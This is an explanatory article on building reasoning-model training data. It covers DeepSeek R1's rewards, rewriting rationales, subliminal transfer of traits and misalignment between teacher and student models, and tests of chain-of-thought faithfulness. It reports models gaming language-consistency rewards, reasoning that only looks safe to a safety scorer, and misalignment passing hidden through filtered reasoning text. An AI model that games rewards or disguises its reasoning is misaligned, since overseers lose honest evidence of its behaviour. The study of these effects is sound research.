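DeepSeek trained Dev1 from V3-Base rather than from R1-Zero, so the drop from R1-Zero's 77.9 on AIME to Dev1's 59.0 doesn't necessarily mean that a human style hurts performance. R1-Zero had 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, while Dev1 had only imitated a few thousand examples. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of this cold-start set. V3-Base scored about 15.6% when R1-Zero's training began, so the cold-start data seems to have raised its score by more than 40 points.

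The later recovery doesn't show that the rewriting was harmless either, because each stage changed several things at once, including the amount of data, the kinds of question and the rewards. R1's final AIME score is 1.9 points above R1-Zero's, or about half a problem on an exam of 30, but R1 still scored below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA Diamond. Those lower scores would fit DeepSeek's suggestion that human habits of thought can hold a model back, but the style may have had nothing to do with them. LiveCodeBench scores rose at every stage, though scores on two other programming tests fell from R1-Zero to Dev1 before recovering.

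DeepSeek's paper does not report how much rewriting the rationales in a human style lowers performance. Measuring this would have required fine-tuning V3-Base twice, once on the filtered rationales as R1-Zero wrote them and once on the rewritten versions of the same rationales.

The style also spread far beyond the original few thousand examples. About 600,000 of the examples used for Dev3 were reasoning rationales, most of them sampled from the model at the end of the first round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek filtered these for readability, dropping any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing and translation, and for some of these V3 wrote a plausible chain of thought. DeepSeek instructed it to use short paragraphs and a conversational tone, and to consider needs that the user hadn't stated.

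DeepSeek then trained smaller models on the same 800,000 examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student model distilled from R1 used human-sounding words and logical connectors much as R1 does. Annotators had introduced this style at least two models before the student.

### Rewarding a style and imitating one

Imitation gave R1 its style, but reinforcement learning could have worn it away. If only the answer and the format earn rewards, the model can reason in any words that help. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages mainly in their reasoning and not in their answers, and that they do so more on harder tasks. DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward:

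R_language = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The program adds this reward to the others. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, so a wrong answer can't outscore a right one on language alone. For example, if both responses follow the format, a right answer with half its reasoning in another language scores 0.5 higher than a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the target language.

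The reward can still have a strong effect because of the way DeepSeek's training method compares responses. The method, called GRPO, samples 16 responses to a question and gives each an advantage:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose all 16 answers are right, eight responses are entirely in the target language, and the other eight are 90% in it. The rewards differ by only 0.1, but each is one standard deviation (0.05) from the mean, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if half the answers were right, half were wrong, and the language never varied. When the model already answers a question reliably, training may only be able to change the wording of its responses.

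DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on the same cold-start data. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during reinforcement learning, so imitating styled examples was not enough to preserve the style. With the reward, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example, so the model learns the tone, the order of steps and the content together, including features that nobody could put into a formula. A reward instead gives one number for text the model wrote itself. It affects only what the formula measures, but it applies throughout training, and the model may find unexpected ways to raise the score. For example, under DeepSeek's formula, a response with 50 English words and 50 Chinese words scores 0.5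 for English. Adding 100 words of English padding raises the score to 0.75 without removing any of the Chinese.

Models have exploited stricter rules. *Think Natively* (2025) gives a reward of 0 if the reasoning and the answer are both entirely in the question's language and −1 otherwise. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined a model trained with a similar reward and a stronger model's judgement of its reasoning. The model often mixed English and Chinese words into its reasoning but included enough of the target language to pass a coarse detector.

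Keeping a model's reasoning in one language can also reduce accuracy. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), performance fell significantly when researchers enforced language consistency through prompts or rewards. On one German question, a model that mixed German and English answered correctly, while a model restricted to German made logical errors. Models trained by imitation stayed in one language almost all the time, 99.7% in one case, but did worse on problems in other languages.

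*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model that had learned to behave differently depending on whether it reasoned in English or Chinese. Reinforcement learning shifted it towards Chinese, although the reward was not based on language. A change in reasoning style may therefore be a side effect of a change in behaviour, and correcting the style would remove evidence that the behaviour had changed.

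R1's last stage included another reward that depended on the reasoning. A safety model scored the whole response, while the helpfulness model scored only the final summary to interfere less with the reasoning. A model can raise its safety score by reasoning more safely or by writing reasoning that only looks safer.

### The text that trains best may be hard to read

R1's conversational style doesn't make its reasoning easy to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of rationale on CoTemp QA, a set of questions about which events in a list of facts overlapped in time:

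- R1's own rationales, kept only when the answer was right
- summaries of these in under 100 words by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's rationale and answer
- short, verifiably correct rationales that a program built from the relevant facts

They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on each kind. R1's raw rationales gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B. The program's correct rationales did worse than the summaries and explanations for all four models.

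They also recruited 25 people to rate each kind. Every participant saw five questions, with only one kind of rationale, and gave scores from 1 to 5. (The paper calls the scores below medians, but a median of whole-number ratings from 25 people would be a whole number, so they are presumably averages.)

| Rationale | "I could follow each step" | No major gaps | Consistent with the facts | Mental demand |
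|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 | 3.46 | 3.33 | 3.34 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Verified by program | 4.84 | 4.72 | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The raw rationales came last on every measure, though their readability scores were slightly above the middle of the scale. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use chains of thought only to improve performance, and should produce separate explanations for users.

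The four kinds of rationale in the experiment differ in length, content and author as well as style, so the results can't show which of these differences helped the models or put off the readers. Length alone might explain much of both results. The study used small models and one fairly simple kind of question, and it limited training examples to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some of R1's rationales short. The faithfulness questions asked participants whether the text had gaps and agreed with the given facts, but participants couldn't judge whether it reflected R1's computation.

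A separate explanation would solve the readability problem by giving the reader a different text. That may suit a customer who wants to know why an answer is correct. It is less useful to someone investigating how R1 reached the answer, because GPT-4o-mini can write a clear explanation without any information about R1's computation beyond what R1 wrote.

A change of style can also affect how well a student model learns, even when it looks purely cosmetic. In the earlier experiment by Chandra and colleagues, human solutions became better training data when a model reworded them. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) pushed the teacher towards styles such as heavy jargon or deliberate dead ends, to stop competitors from copying a model. Most of the teacher's answers were still correct, but students learned less from them.

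### What a rewrite can leave out

Suppose a theatre sells 23 tickets for $155. Adult tickets cost $9 and child tickets $5, and the question asks how many adults came. A model writes this rationale (an invented example):

> Try 12 adults. 108 + 55 = 163, too much. These puzzles like round numbers. 10? 90 + 65 = 155. Yes, 10.

A rewriter with instructions to make it clear and natural produces this:

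> If all 23 were children, I'd have $115. I need $40 more, and each adult adds $4, so there were 10 adults. Let me check: 90 + 65 = 155. Good.

The rewrite leaves out how the model found the answer, which was through a failed attempt and a guess about round numbers. It would still pass an outcome filter, and most reviewers would prefer it, since it has the same answer, every step is true, and it includes a check. But a reader of the rewrite would expect the model to handle any puzzle of this type. If the takings were $147, the method in the rewrite would give 8 at once, while the guess about round numbers would fail.

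The rewrite may well be better training data for arithmetic, because it teaches a method that works, but it is a false record of how the first model reached its answer. Losses like this support the laundering objection, which is that human-style text may hide a model's opaque reasoning instead of making it readable.

A short result from information theory gives the limit of what rewriting can do. Let *C* be the computation that produced the answer, *x* the question, *r* the raw rationale and *r*′ the rewrite. The rewriter sees the question and the raw rationale but not the computation, so

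I(*C*; *r*′ | *x*) ≤ I(*C*; *r* | *x*)

A rewritten rationale can contain at most as much information about the model's computation as the raw text did. If R1-Zero's rationale was unfaithful, no annotator could make it faithful by rewriting it. Rewriting can still make the information easier to use, as when a translation lets an English-speaking reviewer follow reasoning in Chinese.

Some developers remove false starts on purpose. *MiraMind* (2025), which trains models to answer mental health questions, rewrites reasoning as a single path under headings such as "Differential Diagnosis", without self-corrections or speculative branches. It presents the result as more interpretable and argues that visible self-correction and too much hedging can make a clinical judgement less clear. The rewritten text is surely easier to read, but a clinician might want to know that the model first leaned towards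 another diagnosis, and training on the rewritten text teaches the student model to leave that out.

Other developers add self-correction. *SkillFactory* (2025) takes separate attempts at a problem, adds the model's comments on each, and joins them with transition phrases. In the finished text, the model appears to fail, notice its mistake and try again. The model may learn a useful skill from this, but the change of mind in the training text never happened. The examples also always end in success, while real attempts sometimes fail.

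Even an instruction that doesn't mention false starts may remove some of them. In *H²SD* (2026), adding an instruction to rephrase a correct solution reduced a teacher model's preference for repeated checking words such as "but" and "wait". This may be harmful, because *First Try Matters* (2025) found that models trained on text with more reflections were more accurate, even though most of the reflections in reasoning models' text don't change the answer.

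Shortening reasoning carelessly can be worse than leaving it out. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks on websites. The model succeeded on 41.5% of tasks after training with the teacher model's full reasoning and on 33.6% after training with no reasoning. When the developers cut off each block of reasoning at 250 characters, success fell to 26.8%, apparently because the model had learned to stop reasoning partway through.

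### What to preserve and record

A good rewriting instruction separates the wording, which may change, from the events in the reasoning, which may not. A prompt in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) does this fairly well. It gives the rewriter one text for its logic and another for its style, and calls the logic a "factual chain of events you must keep". It also requires the same final answer. For text that people will use to study a model's reasoning, the rewrite should keep:

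- every approach the model tried, in the original order, including those it gave up
- guesses, still worded as guesses, and whatever prompted them
- mistakes, and the step that corrected each one
- doubts, neither stronger nor weaker than in the original
- the point at which the final answer first appears
- any mention of a hint, an instruction or what the user seems to want

The rewriter should mark unreadable passages instead of guessing what they meant. Replacing garbled text with a smooth sentence invents content, and later readers won't be able to tell that it was invented.

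The developer should also log how each example came about:

- the raw rationale, linked to every later version
- the model that wrote it, with its prompt and sampling settings
- how many rationales the model wrote for the question, and which filters rejected the others
- who made each edit, or which model made it and with what prompt
- any sentence in the rewrite with no counterpart in the original
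- whether the reviewer compared the two versions, and what they decided

Keeping the raw text costs almost nothing. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples average about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. They would take up roughly 17 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Reviewers should see the original and rewritten reasoning side by side. To test how well they notice omissions, the developer can delete a false start from some of the rewrites and count how many of these deletions the reviewers catch. A program can also compare how often words like "wait" and "actually" appear before and after rewriting. A sharp drop suggests that the rewriter is removing second thoughts, though a steady count doesn't prove that the remaining ones are real. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts such phrases from a fixed list, but uses the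 counts only to compare conditions because nobody had checked them against human labels.

The record should also state what the text is for. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) repairs a student's reasoning before training on it and treats the repaired text only as a teaching target. That label would suit most rewritten rationales and would stop a later user from mistaking them for evidence of how a model thinks.

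Finally, the developer should choose the rewriting model carefully. In the experiment on English and Chinese reasoning, the researchers had the base model translate its own text to keep an outside translator's style out of the data. An outside rewriter may also introduce traits other than style, since a model can pass on some of its traits through text that seems unrelated to them.

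## Traits that pass from the writing model to the trained model unseen

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from a teacher model to a student model through text that doesn't mention the trait. For example, if a model instructed to love owls writes only lists of numbers, another model trained on those lists may start to name the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in a 2025 preprint, *Subliminal Learning*, and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. The effect matters for model-written rationales because outcome filters, reviewers and rewriting instructions all work on the meaning of the text, and the transfer doesn't seem to depend on meaning.

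### Passing on a preference through numbers

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that the program places before the user's message. It reads something like "You love owls. Owls are your favorite animal."
2. The teacher continues short sequences of random numbers.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. In the original experiments, this removed 23% to 38% of the replies.
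4. The researchers fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the system prompt. The student starts as a copy of the same model as the teacher.
5. The student answers questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word."

*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarizes a result in which students of an owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. A useful control is a second student that also trains on numbers, but from a teacher without the owl-loving system prompt. If only the owl-loving teacher's student comes to prefer owls, training on numbers can't be the cause by itself.

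Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned teachers to be broadly misaligned, meaning the teachers gave harmful answers on many subjects. These teachers passed on their misalignment through number sequences, even after a filter removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect was strong and consistent in OpenAI's models but patchy in open ones. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the original experiments found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

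### The same effect through chains of thought

Cloud and colleagues also had a misaligned teacher model write chains of thought for mathematics problems. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that student models trained on this text became misaligned too, although the text was unrelated to misalignment and a filter had removed visible signs of it. Some traits passed through reasoning text much more strongly than others.

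This result is the most worrying for anyone who collects model-written rationales. The writer of a mathematics solution makes many choices that don't affect the answer, such as which sum to do first or whether to write "so" or "therefore". An outcome filter doesn't check these choices, and a reviewer has no reason to object to them.

Independent tests also found transfer through worked solutions. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, used GSM8K solutions as one of several carriers, alongside numbers, random tokens, chemical symbols and Python code. They gave the teacher one of 30 traits, such as a favourite colour, and measured how training on its text changed the student's probability of naming each of the 30. For a teacher with trait *z* and a possible answer *z*′, the transfer is

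T(*z*, *z*′) = average of log [P_after(*z*′) / P_before(*z*′)]

where the average runs over ten questions. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald, for example, raised the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". A logarithm measures relative change, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. But Zhao and Zhong found the same pattern when they compared final probabilities. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss most of the change.

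Skills, like preferences, can pass on in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters in words wrote answers to ordinary instructions, and a student trained on those answers got better at counting letters.

### Faithful paraphrases

Rewriting is a natural way to test for this effect because the rewriter chooses the words but not the meaning. Gisler and colleagues did this in March 2026. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 plain sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify objects. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, then paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times. In one condition, the researchers used a system prompt to instruct it to love a particular animal and think about it all the time. In the neutral condition, they gave it no system prompt.

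A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also dropped any that contained words linked to the animal, such as "sea", "swim" and "fin" for dolphins. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases per condition and asked each copy 50 questions about its favourite animal, repeating each question 200 times.

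| Teacher's favourite animal | Gain over the neutral student | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | below 0.001 |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | below 0.001 |
| Owl | 3.6 points | 0.131 |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | 0.002 |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | 0.026 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the teacher's preference made no difference. The dolphin and eagle results are clear, the elephant effect is small, and there is no good evidence of an effect for the owl. The wolf result wouldn't be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing five animals. These p-values account for variation between questions but not between training runs, so they probably make the results look more certain than they are.

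In a second experiment, the sentences insulted the animal that the teacher was supposed to love. The dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased lines about how vicious or ugly dolphins are, and its student still gained 18.1 points over the neutral teacher's student. The gain for eagles was 12.8 points. Students of the neutral teacher showed no significant change after training on the same insults, so repeated mention of the animal doesn't explain the result.

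A few paraphrases softened the insults. For example, a claim that ecosystems would benefit from "reallocating dolphin budgets" became a recommendation for "redirecting funds towards dolphins". But a stricter model judge, followed by manual inspection of the paraphrases it rejected, found changes like this in only 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases and 0.1% of the eagle ones.

The study used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, so it doesn't show whether a paraphrase can carry a trait to a different model. No human validated the paraphrases as a whole, so Gisler and colleagues can't fully rule out subtle differences in meaning. Rewriters in a reasoning dataset have much more freedom than these paraphrasers had, so rewriting a rationale in a human style is unlikely to remove a trait and may well add one of the rewriter's own.

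### Traits can pass through scores and selection

A teacher model can pass a trait to a student without writing any of the student's training text. Askin and colleagues compared three ways for a student to learn from a misaligned teacher on harmless prompts. In the first, the student trained on the teacher's text. In the second, it also matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In the third, the student wrote all the text itself, and the teacher supplied only the probability it gave each token the student had chosen. The student picked up misalignment in all three cases, but least strongly when it trained on the teacher's text alone.

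In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a model judging students' responses could pass on its hidden traits, including undesirable ones, even if it gave each response only a single score. They trained the students with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1.

A biased model can also pass on its bias by choosing among existing texts. One method uses a dataset that pairs a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt. It keeps the pairs where prompting the model to have a trait most increases its preference for the preferred response, and a student trained on those pairs picks up the trait. A developer who uses one model to write rationales, a second to filter them and a third to score the student therefore has three models to check.

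### What the theory proves

Cloud and colleagues proved that a student which starts from the same parameters as its teacher tends to follow it, whatever the training text is about. Suppose that both models start with parameters θ₀ and that training moves the teacher a little, to θ_T. The student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, which moves it to θ_S. If squared error measures the gap between their outputs,

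(θ_S − θ₀) · (θ_T − θ₀) ≈ η ‖J(θ_T − θ₀)‖² ≥ 0

Here η depends on the size of the student's step, and J is the matrix that records how each output changes with each parameter. The left-hand side is positive when the student moves partly in the teacher's direction. The right-hand side is a squared length, which can't be negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher, even if the inputs are random numbers. If the teacher's change came from a small training step that made it more likely to name owls, the student's step can't make the student less likely to do so.

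The proof assumes that the two models have the same or nearly the same starting point and that both change only slightly. It covers only a single training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may not stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the start. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) presents evidence that the alignment persists over many steps, but for a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

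The formula also gives no minimum size for the effect, and it doesn't directly cover the best-known experiments, in which the teacher differs from the student only in its system prompt. In those experiments θ_T equals θ₀, so the right-hand side is zero, and the prompt's effect on the student's parameters needs another explanation.

### Competing explanations

Early on, researchers looked for the signal in particular tokens. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so raising a model's probability of "owl" also raises its probability of certain unrelated numbers. Schrodi and colleagues then found the effect survived without the entangled tokens. They traced it to divergence tokens, the rare tokens where teachers with different favourite animals would pick different numbers.

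Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, try to explain how those tokens change the student. A model represents its input internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find the average difference that the owl prompt makes to these activations:

*v* = average activations with the owl prompt − average activations with a neutral prompt

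Adding *v* to a model's activations can make the model behave as if it had an owl prompt, so researchers call *v* a steering vector. Blank and colleagues argue that a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns to add a similar vector to its own activations.

They tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. Removing the vector from a prompted teacher while it wrote the numbers left its student with almost none of the trait, and adding the vector to a teacher with no trait prompt gave its student the trait. In the finished student, cancelling the change along its own learned vector removed more than half of the trait. The account also predicts which traits will pass on. For four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the vector couldn't make the original model name the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences either.

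A steering vector affects the meaning of a model's text, but it also has side effects peculiar to that model. Filtering removes the evidence in the meaning but leaves the evidence in the side effects, which only a similar model can use. This fits the weak transfer between different models. Blank and colleagues don't claim that this explanation is complete, since the vector accounts for only part of the change in Qwen. If they are broadly right, a student will absorb a rough copy of whatever prompt the teacher had while writing, including any instruction about tone.

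Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, put the effect down to the method of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves computing power by freezing each matrix of parameters *W*₀ and training only a small addition to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

The matrices *B* and *A* are thin, α is a scaling factor, and the rank *r* limits how many independent directions the change can take. Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose with rank to a peak, at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and then fell. Transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter.

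The transfer of traits also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher under Qwen's usual system prompt. It named wolves 50.4% of the time under the same prompt but only 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training.

In November 2026, Feng, Springer and colleagues disputed the claim about rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They argued that low ranks need larger learning rates, so they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. The peak disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as rank rose. After training on about 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. They chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so the 87% is close to a worst case.

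Feng and colleagues think low rank matters because it is one way to keep the student's changes simple. Penalising large changes had a similar effect, and students with high-rank adapters went from barely picking up the trait to learning it strongly. Training on more distinct examples also increased transfer. With enough of them, full fine-tuning could produce it, though it needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a model with only 160 million parameters.

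The effect therefore does not seem to come only from LoRA, though LoRA clearly makes it much stronger in ordinary experiments. Full fine-tuning probably reduces the risk when the dataset is modest, but developers who train on hundreds of thousands of rationales from one teacher can rely on it less.

### Transfer between different models

In Cloud and colleagues' number experiments, transfer mostly failed unless the teacher and student came from the same base model or behaved very similarly. Tang and colleagues tested this more systematically on Pythia and OLMo, two families of small research models. They trained thousands of students and counted how many were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was. Every row in the table except the last compares only Pythia models.

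| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
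| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Each row shows more successes than chance would produce, so a shared starting point isn't necessary. But transfer between different models was usually tiny, and the medians leave out students that didn't beat every control. There were exceptions, including one student that gained 61.1 points from a teacher with different starting parameters and data order.

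Part of the signal in these models was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only these frequencies. The random sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, similar changes removed most of the effect.

Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In work that Feng and colleagues discuss, a teacher model with a fondness for something, such as the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions, and a filter removed every answer that seemed to refer to the thing it favored. Students from other model families still picked up the preference. Later studies found that readers and model judges could often identify subtle traces of the preference in the filtered text, and attributed the transfer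 between families to these traces. Rationales are prose, so a developer should expect them to pass on traits both through traces that better filtering might catch and through a model-specific signal that it can't.

### Ten generations of training

In repeated self-training, each model trains on the previous one's text, so a trait could fade or build up over generations. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues followed an owl preference through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (September 2026). They fine-tuned a first teacher to name owls, had it write number sequences and removed everything except digits and punctuation. In each generation, a fresh copy of the original model trained on the filtered sequences and then wrote the numbers for the next. STaR also goes back to the original model in every round.

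The first teacher mentioned owls in all of its answers to questions about choosing an animal, while the original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Averaged over three separate chains, the rate fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. Most of the loss came in the first generation, when the training data changed from owl text to numbers. After that, the rate fell by an average of about a tenth of its previous value per generation.

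These figures come from favourable chains. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because their teachers wrote unusually large amounts of usable data. Another teacher passed on nothing because it wrote mostly words, which the filter removed. The study used LoRA throughout. The trait never grew stronger over the ten generations, but it might behave differently if each generation continued from the previous model's parameters instead of starting afresh.

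A test can also miss a trait, as one did in the tenth generation. With an empty system prompt, none of the 180 answers mentioned owls, yet the models' activations still differed from the original model's in the direction of the first teachers' activations. When Vo and colleagues added a tenth-generation student's average difference to the original model's activations, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even with an empty prompt. The students had kept some of the trait but showed it only under the prompt they had trained with.

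### Precautions for a data builder

Even a careful reading of the text can't rule out this kind of transfer, but it is less clear how dangerous the transfer is. The studies mostly give the teacher one strong trait deliberately, often by instructing it to think about an animal all the time, and then ask the student about that trait directly. Even so, many traits transfer barely or not at all. An ordinary teacher's quirks are likely to be weaker, but misalignment, which would have more serious consequences than a preference for an animal, has also passed through chains of thought.

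The most direct precaution is to test the model that writes the rationales, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. Askin and colleagues found that the writing model largely determines where misalignment shows up in the trained model, while the training text affects how much is passed on. The tests should use the same system prompt that is used to generate the rationales, and should look for related traits as well as the suspected one. Any model that filters, rewrites or scores the text needs the same tests.

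Provenance records make those tests useful later, because a developer who discovers a problem in a teacher after training can look up which students learned from it. The records should include the full prompt, since that may be what the student learns. A developer can also train a small control student on rationales that a trusted model wrote for the same questions, and compare its behaviour with that of a student trained on the new rationales.

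A program may be able to find traits in the data that readers can't. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method that searches for the system prompt that best predicts a dataset. It first fits a string of artificial, unreadable token values, then asks the model to put the string into words and keeps the sentences that predict the data best. On number sequences from teacher models with a favorite animal, it named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while most of the other methods tested never did. It sometimes named the trait even when a student trained on the data didn't show it. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt.

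Finally, the developer can choose a teacher from a different model family. This should weaken the model-specific signal, but prose can still carry traits across families, and the evidence on how often this happens is mixed. The developer would also lose any gain in accuracy from using a teacher in the same family. This precaution isn't possible in self-training, because the model is its own teacher.

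## Testing whether the trained model's answers depend on its written reasoning

To find out whether a model's answers depend on its rationales, a developer has to change the rationale or the question and run the model again, because reading the rationales can't show this. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced several of the tests that researchers still use. They ran these tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with chains of thought that averaged four sentences.

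Each test can rule out one way for a chain of thought to be unfaithful, but no test can prove that it is faithful, because nobody has a separate record of the model's computation to compare it with.

### Two checks to run first

The developer should first check that the trained model still writes a chain of thought. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate chain of thought. This training often made the models stop writing complete chains. In several cases, accuracy stayed high among the responses that still had one, so much of the problem was not visible in the answer scores. Leaving the missing reasoning out of the training loss greatly reduced the problem. A dataset that mixes full rationales with bare answers may carry a similar risk.

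The developer should also ask the model for answers with no chain of thought. If it does almost as well without one, it can get most of its answers from the question alone, and the developer will learn very little from editing the chain.

### Cutting the reasoning short

In the first test, the developer deletes the end of the chain of thought and asks for the answer immediately. Lanham and colleagues cut each chain after every sentence in turn and counted how often the model gave the same answer as with the full chain. If *m*(*k*) is the share of matching answers after *k* sentences, their score is roughly the average of 1 − *m*(*k*), which is zero if the answer never changes. They scored the second test, which inserts an error, in the same way.

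| Question set | Score, cutting short | Score, inserted error | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

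The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% on ARC Easy. Greater dependence on the chain did not always mean greater accuracy. Answers depended on the chain more on LogiQA than on any other dataset except AQuA, yet accuracy rose by only a point. On HellaSwag, the chain lowered accuracy.

If removing the end of the written reasoning changes the model's answer, the ending affected the answer, though perhaps only because the last sentence stated it. If the answer stays the same, the model had probably reached it earlier, but the reasons it wrote could still be accurate, just as an engineer who sees at a glance that a bridge is unsafe can give the true reason afterwards.

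The result also depends on the size of the model. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, answers depended less on the reasoning as the models got larger or the sums got easier. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from a small trial model will hold for a larger one.

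### Inserting an error

In the second test, the developer puts a mistake into one step, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. In one of Lanham and colleagues' questions, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to work out what share of the whole population has at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When they changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model clearly used the false step to work out 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and the model then chose 4.67%.

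In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a larger version of this test. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps, then changed one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through its reasoning.

| Question set | Gemma's accuracy before any edit | Answers that followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
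| BBH (hard reasoning puzzles) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Gemma followed errors more often on questions it found harder. The type of error could have explained this, since the GSM8K edits changed numbers or operations and the other edits changed claims. But when Jia and Mu swapped the error types, Gemma followed 6.5% of the false claims on GSM8K and 64.5% of the false numbers on a set of BBH arithmetic problems. The BBH figure in the table may be somewhat too high, because human readers checked one group of cases counted as following the error and judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of them.

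A model that answers correctly after an error is inserted into its reasoning may have ignored the text, or it may have read it, noticed the mistake and written something like "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". In the second case the model is using its written reasoning well, but a test that only checks whether the answer changed would score both cases the same. They are also hard to tell apart by reading. When Jia and Mu had a model judge the recovered answers under four different instructions, the share it labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%. Whether the tested model had followed the error to a wrong answer was much easier to judge, and two human annotators agreed on this in all 500 cases they read.

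DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed fewer of the errors inserted into its reasoning than the ordinary chat models did. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning on R1's text, so it presumably learned to check its work by imitation. A student model trained on text full of checking may therefore look less dependent on its reasoning because it catches the errors.

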